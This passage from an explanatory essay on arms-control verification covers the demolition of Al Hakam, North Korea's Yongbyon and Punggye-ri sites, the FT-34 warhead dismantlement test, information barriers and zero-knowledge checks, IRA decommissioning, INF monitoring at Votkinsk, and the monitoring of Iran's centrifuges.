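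These totals cover only declared weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that many countries have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can block it. But the OPCW acknowledges that no state had requested one by late 2025.

### Al Hakam

Under Resolution 687, UNSCOM decided what would happen to each of Iraq's biological weapons factories, and Iraq had no right to apply to convert them. The largest was Al Hakam, a remote site southwest of Baghdad with about 20 large buildings spread over an area of desert about three by six kilometres.

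Iraq first presented the plant as a civilian producer of single-cell protein, an animal feed made by growing microbes in tanks. Between 1991 and 1996 the plant did make a harmless biological insecticide based on *Bacillus thuringiensis*. This bacterium is closely related to the one that causes anthrax, and the same equipment can grow and dry both. Several people told the Iraq Survey Group (2004) that the insecticide work was cover for the plant's equipment and capability.

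The cover worked for a while. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, cites a former UNSCOM official's account of an internal inspection report which concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to make biological weapons. The report infuriated some of the inspectors on the visit. A team could easily disagree, because a fermenter that grows insecticide looks the same as one that grows anthrax. Inspectors who judge a plant by the absence of features such as heavy containment are also assuming that the owner cares about workers' safety as much as they do.

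The site's history was more informative than its equipment. According to an account by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq could produce no public announcement of what was supposed to be one of the largest protein plants in the world. No foreign contractor or supplier had visited. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for an imported fermenter, claiming it was for a different site under different management. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had built Al Hakam to develop, produce, store and test biological weapons.

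Demolition of the plant took over a month in May and June 1996. Iraq supplied the labour, as Germany had under the Treaty of Versailles. A UN team of 20 people from seven countries, including demolition experts, engineers, scientists and doctors, supervised the work. According to the United Nations (1996), the workers blew up every building with high explosives and removed the water, sewage and electrical systems. They also smashed several hundred pieces of equipment and set them in concrete so that nobody could repair them. UNSCOM had spent several years documenting the plant to decide what should be destroyed.

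Iraq kept some furniture, air conditioners, chillers and other equipment with ordinary uses. UNSCOM planned to tag the most important of these items and monitor what Iraq did with them. UNSCOM also left the roads intact so that inspectors could drive out and check that nobody was rebuilding the site.

One argument for sparing the plant was that Iraq, short of food and under an embargo, could use the insecticide and animal feed. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM, answered in a UN video quoted in The Irish Times' *UN completes destruction of Iraqi germ warfare plant* that the site was dangerous because it was "especially designed for production of biological weapons". He was right about the design, but that does not fully settle whether the plant had to be destroyed, since the Chemical Weapons Convention allows owners to convert plants designed to make chemical weapons.

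The better argument is that conversion would not have worked at Al Hakam. A biological plant makes anthrax with the same ordinary fermenters and dryers it would need to make insecticide, so inspectors could not have removed one capability without the other. At a nerve agent plant, they can destroy the specialised equipment and leave the ordinary pumps and tanks. If the machines at Al Hakam had been left running, inspectors would have had to notice any change of product. Iraq had lied about the site for four years, so UNSCOM would have needed people there almost permanently, and it could not count on staying in Iraq. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998, and they left that December.

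UNSCOM therefore selected equipment for destruction by its history. It wrecked the several hundred pieces that Iraq had bought for the biological weapons programme or used in it. The rule is clear, but applying it requires knowing the equipment's history, and it would not cover an identical fermenter in a vaccine factory.

### The cooling tower at Yongbyon

North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. On 27 June 2008, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower, a concrete structure about 20 metres high, in front of foreign television crews and an American diplomat, Sung Kim. The United States reportedly paid for the demolition. North Korea had handed over a declaration of its nuclear activities the day before, and the pictures made it look as though the programme was ending.

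Demolishing the tower was the most visually striking part of a more substantial effort to disable the facilities at Yongbyon. North Korea had shut down the reactor in July 2007, and IAEA inspectors had returned to monitor it. Since that November, American specialists had been at Yongbyon overseeing about a dozen steps to disable the reactor, the plant that made its fuel and the plant that extracted plutonium from spent fuel. In one of these steps, workers had already removed the tower's cooling equipment, so the explosion destroyed only an empty shell. Together, the steps were meant to delay a restart by about a year.

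The people at the site could see which parts workers had cut or removed, count the fuel rods coming out of the reactor, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. But they could not establish how much plutonium North Korea already had. North Korea had supplied more than 18,000 pages of operating records, but to check those records, inspectors needed samples of the reactor's graphite and of the waste from the extraction plant. North Korea refused to commit in writing to allowing samples, and the talks broke down at the end of the year.

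In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors. It restarted the extraction plant to process the spent fuel it had removed during the disabling. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a new uranium enrichment plant in a building where the fuel factory's equipment had been disabled two years earlier.

North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and satellite images showed steam by the end of August. It never needed to rebuild the tower, because it had connected the reactor to a new cooling system that used river water.

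### The tunnels at Punggye-ri

North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests in tunnels under a mountain at Punggye-ri. In April 2018, before a planned summit with President Trump, Kim Jong Un announced that he would close the site. South Korea's government reported that he had also promised to invite experts from South Korea and the United States, but North Korea invited only journalists.

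Reporters from five countries travelled to the mountain on 24 May. North Korean officials had confiscated their radiation detectors on arrival. Guides showed them explosives at the tunnel entrances, then led them to viewing points several hundred metres away, where they watched three entrances and a number of buildings blow up. North Korea said a fourth tunnel had been out of use since the first test in 2006.

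The reporters could confirm that there had been explosions and that rubble covered the entrances afterwards, but they could not tell how far into the mountain the tunnels had collapsed. An expert team with access could have surveyed the tunnels beforehand, checked where the charges were and measured how much had fallen in. It could also have taken samples, which might have revealed what materials the bombs contained. This may be one reason North Korea did not want experts there. In October 2018, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that Kim had agreed to let inspectors visit, but no visit followed.

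In early March 2022, satellite images showed people digging a new entrance to the southern tunnel beside the collapsed one. By June the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, had reported signs that North Korea had reopened the tunnel, possibly to prepare for a test. The work took about three months, which strongly suggests that much of the tunnel behind the entrance had survived.

### Watching an event and verifying a loss of capability

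The journalists at Punggye-ri and the film crews at Yongbyon accurately reported the destruction they saw, but their audiences wanted to know how long North Korea would need to resume the activities that the destroyed structures had made possible. To estimate that, an inspector has to consider everything each activity requires and every way of supplying it.

Suppose a reactor needs fuel, cooling and working controls before it can restart. The owner would need nine months to make fuel, six to restore the cooling and three to repair the controls. If different crews can do these jobs at the same time, the restart takes nine months, as long as the slowest job. Demolishing the cooling tower would look dramatic, but if it lengthened the cooling work to eight months, the restart would still take nine. Wrecking the fuel factory so that new fuel takes 30 months would delay the restart by 21 months.

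The owner may also have more than one way to do each job, as the river at Yongbyon showed. The general rule is

time to restore a capability = the shortest time over all available routes, where each route takes as long as its slowest job

An estimate of restart time must first add up the times of jobs that have to be done one after another. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses restart time in its rule for weapons factories that countries temporarily convert to destroy weapons. The OPCW annex requires that restarting production at such a plant take at least as long as at a plant that had been closed and was under maintenance. Inspectors can check that only by working out what a restart would involve.

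The demolition at Al Hakam destroyed the buildings, utilities and fermenters, so Iraq would have had to build a new plant to replace it. Iraq could probably have resumed anthrax production fastest with fermenters at other sites, so UNSCOM had to tag and monitor equipment across the country. At Yongbyon, the IAEA and American teams had enough access to estimate that restoring the reactor would take about a year.

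At Punggye-ri, measuring the length of collapsed tunnel would have given the outside world more information than all the film. A 20-metre collapse and a 400-metre collapse look the same from a viewing point across the valley, but a crew that digs five metres a day could get past the first in four days and would need 80 for the second.

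## Confirming destruction when observers may not see the design

An owner can prove that a tunnel has collapsed by letting inspectors measure it. Proving that a nuclear warhead has been dismantled is harder, because opening it in front of inspectors would show them how it works. A rival could use the design to find weaknesses, and a country without nuclear weapons could use it to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make such weapons. The IAEA says that it must be able to draw credible and independent conclusions, but that each state must make sure the agency learns nothing about design or manufacture.

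The INF Treaty avoided this conflict by letting owners remove the warheads before destroying the missiles. Data centres also hold commercial and military secrets, but most government work on the problem has been about warheads.

### Field Test FT-34

In the 1960s the United States offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would move 40,000. Each side would obtain the uranium by destroying warheads while the other's inspectors checked. Before acting on the offer, the United States tested the procedure with American participants. The test was part of Project CLOUD GAP, a programme set up in 1963 to find out whether arms control measures would work in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' online archive *Project CLOUD GAP* holds records of the programme. According to a memorandum in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud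 Gap* (1967) file, the commission's staff had thought the test would be of doubtful value.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Field Test FT-34 Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) is still unusually informative because the organisers used real weapons and deliberately tried to deceive the inspectors. Between June and October 1967, they sent 40 nuclear weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes through four American weapons plants, in identical batches of ten real and eight fake. Teams of two or four inspectors, nearly all serving officers, examined each batch and then followed the materials from plant to plant, but did not see anyone take the weapons apart.

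The organisers varied how closely the teams could look. The last column counts the secrets exposed at all stages of the exercise.

| Access to the weapons | Real weapons called correctly | Fakes called correctly | All calls correct | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh the outside, with markings and doors taped over | 85% | 3% | 48% | 34 |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 68% | 41 |
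| Also take photographs and use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 92% | 53% | 75% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 80% | 112 |

An inspector who called every item real would have been right 56% of the time. Teams with the lowest access did worse, calling 15% of the real weapons fake and catching only 3% of the fakes. The agency concluded that many of their judgments were guesses.

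The X-ray plates helped a great deal, but inspectors still accepted 38% of the fakes, and no team got a whole batch right. In a batch of 18, inspectors would accept about nine or ten real weapons and three fakes, so roughly a quarter of the items they accepted would be fake.

The fakes were simple. One was a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium hung in foam plastic, and another was an inert artillery shell with uranium inside. The best was a converted warhead section from the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, which the fake's designers expected to pass at every level of access. All the fakes contained some fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion), so detecting radiation alone did little to show that a weapon was real.

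Secrets also leaked in ways nobody had planned for. Inspectors could measure an antenna on the outside of one weapon and work out the frequency of its radar. They deduced the dimensions of plutonium cores from empty shipping containers, which were unclassified. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analyzing it revealed classified information.

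The agency estimated that using a special building, masking the weapons and thoroughly crushing the components could cut the number of secrets exposed at the lowest level of access from 34 to one, but inspectors would then have very little reason to believe what they were told. In a paper exercise, reviewers identified every weapon correctly once they had full details of its disassembly. Experts scored the value of that information to a foreign country at 445, compared with 97 for the X-ray level. Getting the last fifth of the answers right therefore meant revealing additional information worth about three and a half times as much as everything revealed at the X-ray level.

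The laboratory results were worse. Inspectors checked the recovered uranium and plutonium in the host's laboratories, where staff tampered with 187 operations by swapping materials or adjusting instruments by remote control. The inspectors caught seven, mostly because of faulty equipment or careless staff, including a technician who remarked in front of a team that somebody had changed part of a spectrometer the night before. Three professional scientists who repeated the work caught no tampering.

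Weighing everything did not help either. The weight of the weapons that went in and the weight of the materials that came out differed by as much as 800 pounds. This was only about 3% of the weight of a batch, but 93% of the weight of the fissile material recovered from a batch.

### Following a warhead into a closed room

Most later schemes accept that inspectors will not watch the dismantling. They try to control what enters and leaves the room instead. The details vary, but a typical sequence goes like this:

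1. At a missile base or store, inspectors identify a warhead in its container, record its number and attach a seal. Choosing one from a missile on duty is a good precaution, because an owner is unlikely to rely on dummies for its own defence.
2. The host moves the container. Inspectors check the seal when it arrives, and cameras watch any place where it waits. One common seal is a loop of optical fibres whose ends form a random pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern, which changes if someone cuts the loop and joins it again.
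3. A radiation detector checks that the container holds what a warhead should contain.
4. Inspectors search the empty dismantling room, with detectors, for hidden material and extra exits.
5. The host's technicians take the container inside and dismantle the warhead while the inspectors guard the door.
6. The parts come out in separate containers. Inspectors confirm that fissile material is in the containers declared to hold it and absent from those with explosives and other components.
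7. They search the room again, seal the fissile material and put it in monitored storage.

If all seven steps work, the inspectors know that the fissile material and the explosives went in together and came out apart. They don't need to know the shape of either. But the chain of custody only preserves what was in the container at the first step, so it can't reveal that the object was a dummy from the start. Measuring a warhead also needs careful support from a chain of custody, according to a British working paper published by the Acronym Institute. Otherwise the host could show inspectors a real warhead and dismantle something else.

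The inspectors also need managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. The FT-34 hosts limited access with curtains, plastic sheeting and fixed walking routes. Later exercises added negotiated rules for what inspectors may carry, touch and record. Inspectors cannot tell from a curtain whether it hides a legitimate secret or a violation, so a good protocol gives them another way to check whenever the host blocks the obvious one, such as scanning a shrouded object for neutrons.

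### Turning a measurement into yes or no

A detector good enough to recognise a warhead also collects data that could help someone copy it. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, so that the IAEA could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons even while it was still in a secret form.

Their main solution was attribute measurement, which checks whether an object has a few agreed properties. A presentation from JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency, sets out the tests in order. The first looks for plutonium, which emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. The second uses the same rays to check that the plutonium is weapons-grade, usually defined for this purpose as having no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239. The third finds the mass. Plutonium-240 often splits on its own, releasing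 several neutrons at almost the same moment, and a counter can estimate how much there is from these bursts. Then

total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 ÷ fraction of the plutonium that is plutonium-240

If the counter finds 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that it makes up 6% of the plutonium, the object contains 2 kilograms of plutonium. That figure might be secret, so the inspectors learn only whether it exceeds a threshold both sides agreed on in advance.

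An information barrier is equipment that keeps the rest of the measurement data from observers. In *NORSAR Scientific Report 1-2012*, Mykkeltveit (2012) describes the simplest version, which processes data from a measuring device and typically shows the result as a green or red light. The detector and computer sit in a shielded case with no outside connection. If somebody opens the case, a well-designed system cuts the power and erases all its measurements. An American prototype shown to a Russian delegation also tested whether plutonium was symmetrical. It compared readings from eight banks of neutron detectors, and the object failed if any bank's reading differed from the average by more than 15%.

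The weakness of attributes is that an owner can satisfy them without using a warhead. Negotiators must set the mass threshold low enough that every genuine weapon passes and the number reveals little. One of the FT-34 fakes contained a 3-kilogram cylinder of uranium-235, which might well satisfy a low threshold for uranium.

Template measurement is harder to fool. The parties record the radiation pattern of one warhead that they accept as genuine, and the barrier then shows whether each later warhead matches it. A lump of plutonium in foam would not match. But the recorded pattern is secret, so it has to stay in the host's country under seals from both sides. The method also fails if the first warhead was a fake, because the later fakes will match it.

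The Trilateral Initiative made considerable technical progress. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 meetings and other joint events, and the VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* regards the method for verifying secret forms of plutonium as one of the most important results. The group also drafted a model agreement and discussed how to pay for the inspections. But the parties had made no legal commitment to use any of this, as Shea pointed out in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) while the effort was still running. It ended when the political mood changed in Washington and Moscow. When scientists demonstrated a prototype of the measuring system in 2009, there was no agreement under which to use it.

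### Who built the box?

A green light is convincing only if both sides trust the equipment that produces it. The host worries that the inspectors have hidden a transmitter or a memory chip in the box, while the inspectors worry that the host has wired it to show green for anything. FT-34 gave inspectors good reason for this worry, since the host's own instruments had misled even professional scientists.

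Joint design addresses part of this problem. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) has authors from two American weapons laboratories, the IAEA and two Russian institutes. When engineers from both sides agree on every circuit and line of code, each side can check the plans for tricks, but they still need to know that the equipment actually used matches those plans.

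Random selection helps with that. Suppose the parties build ten identical boxes. Just before the inspection, the inspectors draw one at random for the measurement and four more to take home and cut open. If the host has tampered with two boxes, the inspectors have about an 11% chance of drawing a tampered box for the measurement and taking home four clean ones, and a two-in-three chance of taking home at least one tampered box. The host's chance of success is even lower if it tampers with only one box or with more than two.

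The host can select boxes of its own and search them for transmitters. After the measurement, it will not let the working box leave the site, because traces of the data might remain inside. The inspectors therefore have to finish their checks before the box is used on a warhead, and both sides have to seal it between the checks and the measurement. The inspectors can also test it openly on unclassified plutonium and on a source with no plutonium, because a box that shows green for both can't tell whether plutonium is present.

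### Rehearsals with borrowed roles

According to Hoibraten (2011), Britain and Norway carried out the first work of this kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They started with what they considered the easiest task, verifying the dismantlement of one warhead out of many. In June 2009, they swapped roles at a mock-up dismantling facility, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain playing the inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. This protected real British designs and let British officials experience being kept out of rooms.

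The visit was the first field test of two information barriers that the UK and Norway had designed together, according to a UK Government (2010) paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. It showed that a country without nuclear weapons could help to design the equipment as well as use it. But the barriers never had to protect a real secret, and in the scenario the host itself chose the class of warhead that it invited inspectors to check. After another exercise in 2010, the two countries added a new line of research to their work on access and barriers, which the United Nations' *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) calls "confidence in verification processes".

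Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, describe how Britain and the United States spent part of 2010 and 2011 as the fictional rivals Avalonia and Tachonia. They negotiated the radiation detectors, the seals and the rules for using them, then held a monitoring visit to verify the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes from the exercise that participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt. The two countries are close allies that have shared nuclear secrets since the 1950s, and real rivals would presumably be quicker to suspect each other when a detector failed or a door was locked.

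The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has tried the sequence with more countries. *10 Years of Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Bufford, 2024) lists 31 countries and the European Union as members. In September 2019, France and Germany ran the partnership's first exercise devoted to the closed-door stage. NTI, the American foundation that helps lead the partnership, describes two days of training and three of inspection, with real monitoring equipment and harmless radioactive sources in place of weapon material. The inspectors had to make sure that nobody diverted nuclear material during a dismantling they could not see. A second exercise followed at Jülich in Germany in April 2022 (University of Hamburg).

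These exercises tested procedures with cooperative hosts, so unlike FT-34, they don't show how often inspectors would catch a determined cheat. In a later tabletop exercise in Brussels, teams of hosts and inspectors worked through the dismantling stages in an imaginary nuclear-armed state. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that tough challenges remain but that existing technologies and procedures should make multilateral monitoring possible. Nobody has yet used these technologies and procedures on a real warhead under a treaty.

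### Measuring without collecting the secret

A flaw in all information barriers is that the box briefly holds the secret. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the design. They borrowed cryptography's idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

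The host fires neutrons through an object at a grid of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Without further steps, the bubbles would form a picture of the object, much like an X-ray, with fewer bubbles behind the thick parts. To hide this picture, the host secretly preloads the grid with the opposite pattern before the inspection. If a thick part should let through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles, the host preloads about 700 behind it, and if a thin part should give 900, the host preloads about 100. A genuine warhead brings the detectors behind both parts to about 1,000, so the inspectors see an even grid with no picture.

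If the host presents a fake that lets through enough neutrons to produce 450 bubbles in a detector where it should produce 300, that detector ends up with about 1,150 bubbles instead of 1,000. Random variation around 1,000 is typically about 32, the square root of the count, so an excess of 150 is very unlikely to be chance.

Random variation in the bubble counts could also reveal information. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, and inspectors who ran the test often enough could work out the thickness from the small scatter. The host therefore has to vary the preload at random too. If both counts follow a Poisson distribution, so does their total, and every detector then has the same average and the same scatter.

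A dishonest host could preload detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which one to use on a trusted warhead and which on the warhead under test. A host with one honest set and one dishonest set has an even chance of escaping detection. Over ten independent tests, the chance falls to one in 1,024.

In 2016 a team including Glaser and Goldston showed experimentally that they could tell whether two objects matched without revealing what the objects looked like. They used arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later tested a related method that used neutrons to recognise particular isotopes, with molybdenum and tungsten in place of weapon materials.

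The method usefully removes the need to trust a computer, but it still needs a trusted warhead to compare against, and the host must keep the preloads secret permanently. The host also has reason to worry that a genuine warhead will fail the test. If it differs slightly from the template, perhaps because of its age, the uneven grid will reveal something about the difference.

### A general and two clergymen

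Northern Ireland solved a similar problem without detectors. Under the peace process that followed the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the Irish Republican Army (IRA) was supposed to give up its weapons. Rifle designs were not secret, but IRA leaders feared that public destruction would look like surrender, and the guns might have carried evidence linking members to killings. British law therefore barred forensic tests on surrendered arms and barred using the arms as evidence in court.

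The British and Irish governments had already created an independent commission on decommissioning, led by John de Chastelain, a retired Canadian general. In December 2004 a wider political deal collapsed, partly because the IRA refused to provide photographs of the destruction. Ian Paisley, whose Democratic Unionist Party was by then the largest party favouring union with Britain, wanted them. The IRA offered instead to let two clergymen watch.

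In September 2005 the commissioners, with Father Alec Reid, a Catholic priest, and the Reverend Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, saw the IRA put its remaining arms "beyond use". The commission made an inventory of the arms and compared it with estimates from the British and Irish security services. The estimates drew on information from Libya, which had shipped the IRA many of its heavier weapons in the 1980s and later told Britain about the shipments. The inventory was consistent with the estimates, and on 26 September the commission announced that it believed the IRA had given up all its arms.

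The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning published no photographs or inventory of the IRA's weapons and did not describe how they were destroyed. The British, Irish and American governments accepted its word. The two clergymen who witnessed the destruction said they were certain the weapons had been destroyed. Ian Paisley rejected the announcement because the public had nothing to examine. He also argued that the clergymen were not independent, since the IRA had approved them.

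Paisley's objection to the secrecy was fair, but photographs would not have settled the harder question of whether the IRA had handed over all its weapons. Like the delegates in the market square, the clergymen could vouch for the weapons they saw but not for any in an arms dump they had never visited. In early 2006 another official body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, disclosed reports that some IRA weapons had not been handed over. The Irish police told the decommissioning commission that their reliable sources had produced no such intelligence, and the decommissioning commission stood by its finding.

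Paisley went into government with the IRA's political allies, Sinn Féin, in May 2007, still without photographs of the decommissioning. By then the IRA had kept to its ceasefire for nearly two more years, and Sinn Féin had agreed to support the police. The decommissioning had made the coalition possible, but I doubt the clergymen's testimony changed many minds in Paisley's party.

### What people outside the room have to trust

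Almost no one who relies on a verified dismantling will see it happen. Voters and allied governments will be told that the measuring equipment showed a green light, much as people in Belfast were told that the two clergymen who witnessed the IRA's disarmament were satisfied.

With a chain of custody, outsiders have to trust that the first container held a real warhead and that nobody defeated the seals afterwards. With attribute measurement, they have to trust that a few thresholds are enough to tell a warhead from a lump of plutonium, and that the engineers would have found any tampering with the box. A template or a zero-knowledge test makes it less likely that a lump of plutonium would pass as a warhead, but depends heavily on one reference warhead. The neutron method also involves probability and physics that most politicians will have to trust their advisers to assess.

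In Northern Ireland, outsiders had to trust the eyesight and honesty of a few named people. This method was cheap and easier to understand, but nobody could repeat the test or check the records later. The commission kept its inventory secret even in its final report in 2011.

The choice of witnesses matters whichever method the parties use. A government inspecting a rival's warheads sends its own experts, so the side with most reason to doubt is represented. When the IRA disarmed in 2005, unionists had the most doubts but no representative present. A third witness chosen by Paisley might have persuaded more of them than any photograph, if the IRA had agreed to admit that person.

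## Watching for rebuilding and replacement

An owner can start rebuilding or replacing weapons once the witnesses to their destruction have left. To watch for this, the INF Treaty let each side make a final visit to every site the other had emptied, return later at short notice, and keep a permanent team outside one factory. Iran accepted closer and longer monitoring under a 2015 nuclear deal, but by the end of 2026 inspectors could do almost none of it.

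### The last visit and the surprise visit

A country closing a missile base told the other side the closing date in advance. Inspectors then had 60 days to check that the missiles, launchers and support equipment were gone and that all work connected with them had stopped. The On-Site Inspection Agency counts 100 of these close-out inspections by American teams up to June 1994 and 27 by Soviet or Russian teams.

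A close-out inspection shows only that a base was empty on one day. To discourage owners from moving missiles back in, the treaty gave each side a quota of short-notice visits. The quota was 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five, or 185 in all. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice but named the site only after landing. The host then had an hour to stop missiles from leaving the site, as in a baseline inspection. By June 1994 each side had made 105 quota visits, all that the treaty had allowed by then.

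The Soviet Union had 130 declared sites. If the Americans picked 20 of them at random in a year, they had a 15% chance of visiting a single site with hidden missiles. If ten sites had hidden missiles, the chance of visiting at least one was about 82%. As with sampling munitions, a large violation was much easier to catch than a small one. Inspectors also had no right to visit unlisted sites. General Roland Lajoie, the American agency's first director, conceded in an interview quoted by Harahan that INF inspection was not an "anytime/anywhere" system.

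### Living at the factory gate

The most troublesome factory was Votkinsk, which still made the SS-25, a permitted missile. The SS-25's first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20 from the outside, and both missiles travelled in closed canisters. The factory could have shipped a new SS-20 by rail in an SS-25 canister, and satellites would not have shown the difference. The treaty therefore provided for portal monitoring, the permanent observation of everything large enough to matter that enters or leaves a site, though at Votkinsk the inspectors only had to check what left.

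The United States was not assembling any missile that resembled a banned one. To keep the arrangement reciprocal, the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor a former production plant instead, the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

On 2 July 1988, Colonel Douglas Englund led 24 Americans to Votkinsk, and Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived in Magna with 21 Soviet inspectors. According to Harahan, each team could have up to 30 members. They could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter day and night but could not enter the plant. Relief groups came every three weeks at Votkinsk and every month at Magna. The right to monitor lasted 13 years, but it could lapse after three if neither country assembled a look-alike missile for a year. The Soviet Union kept building SS-25s, so both teams stayed.

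At Votkinsk, vehicles too small to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage could leave without further checks. Inspectors used sensors and scales to measure larger trucks and railway cars, and they could look inside one if the Soviet side said it held no missile. If the Soviet side declared an SS-25, the inspectors measured the canister, but they could have a canister opened only eight times a year. The Soviet team at Magna checked departing vehicles in a similar way for Pershing II stages.

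Opening eight canisters a year would have been weak protection on its own. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and four of them were SS-20s, inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have had only a 35% chance of finding an SS-20. The treaty therefore also let them take images of the contents. It allowed a permitted missile to look like a banned missile on the outside in only one stage, so an X-ray of the second stage was enough to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20.

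By early 1990 the Americans had installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could image a missile in its canister. The two governments had not fully agreed on how to operate it, and Soviet officials worried that it would reveal more of the SS-25's design than the treaty required. In March the plant shipped missiles unscanned over the inspectors' protests, and the United States called this a violation. The two sides agreed on operating procedures within weeks and scanning became routine, although the inspectors never scanned the missiles that had already left. It probably helped that they needed only the dimensions of one stage, not an image of the whole missile.

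The INF inspectors left both plants in 2001. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START until that treaty expired in December 2009. New START instead required Russia to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, but no inspectors remained at the gate to check these notices.

The next serious dispute about the INF Treaty began in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. American intelligence later said Russia had probably begun developing it by the mid-2000s, within a few years of the inspectors' departure from Votkinsk. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the treaty, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Another decade of inspections at the Votkinsk gate would not have caught the missile, because its maker, Novator, is in Yekaterinburg, about 400 kilometres away.

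### Concrete at Arak, seals at Natanz

Iran's 2015 deal with six world powers was meant to block two routes to a bomb. The reactor under construction at Arak could have produced plutonium. Iran's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate uranium-235, could have enriched uranium to weapons grade. Iran disabled the reactor's core but put most of the centrifuges into storage.

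After Iran removed the Arak reactor's core vessel and filled its openings with concrete, the IAEA (2016) verified that the vessel could no longer be used in a reactor. At Natanz, the main enrichment plant, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from over 16,000 to 5,060. *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* (Arms Control Association) notes that all the dismantled machines went into storage under IAEA seal. Iran also shipped 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium abroad, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017).

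To reverse the work at Arak, Iran would have needed a new reactor vessel, which is large and specialised. It would then have had to finish the reactor, run it for perhaps a year and build a plant to extract the plutonium. Stored centrifuges, by contrast, need only pipes, power and space in a hall, so a team that has installed thousands of them can put a group back in weeks or months.

Later events support that comparison, although they make the concrete look more effective than it was. Iran had its first dismantled centrifuges running again within a few months of deciding to reinstall them. The Arak reactor was still unfinished in June 2025, more than nine years after Iran removed the vessel, but Iran had been building a redesigned version that the deal allowed and may not have tried to restore the old one. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, claimed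 that Iran had secretly bought duplicate tubes for the vessel before filling the originals. If he was telling the truth, Iran could have restored the reactor more quickly than one would expect from the concrete alone.

A broken seal at Natanz would show inspectors that Iran had started bringing the machines back into use, though the seals added almost nothing to the time this would take.

### The machines go back

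President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. In September 2019 Iran told the IAEA that it would reinstall two cascades, or linked groups, of advanced centrifuges that it had removed under the deal. By November 2020 it was enriching uranium in 174 advanced centrifuges in the underground halls at Natanz, and it added more the following year. It was enriching uranium to 20% by January 2021 and to 60% by April. Reaching 60% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90%.

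Inspectors could see and report all of this, so the seals and visits still gave warning. Newly made centrifuges were harder to track. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted in the deal, including inspectors' access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Cameras kept recording there under a temporary arrangement, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions.

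In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj damaged some of the cameras. Iran removed them and kept inspectors out for months, and when the IAEA examined the cameras, the memory from one was missing. According to the IAEA, its head, Rafael Grossi, told his board nine months into the temporary arrangement that repeatedly extending it had become a significant challenge, and that the lack of access to Karaj was "seriously affecting" the agency's ability to restore its knowledge. In June 2022, after the board censured Iran over other matters, Iran took down 27 cameras and did not hand over the recordings.

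### Why inspectors cannot fill a gap by coming back

The inspectors were losing what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken ability to account for items since somebody last verified them. They maintain it with seals, cameras, records and repeated visits. A chain of custody gives the same assurance for an object on its way to destruction, while continuity of knowledge usually covers a whole stock for years.

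Suppose inspectors count 10,000 centrifuges on the day the cameras stop, then return 1,000 days later. The workshops could make up to ten a day, so the owner may have made up to 10,000 more. The owner says it made 4,000, and the inspectors find 14,000 centrifuges in the halls it opens to them. The count matches the declaration, but it would also match if the owner had made 9,000 and hidden 5,000 in a tunnel.

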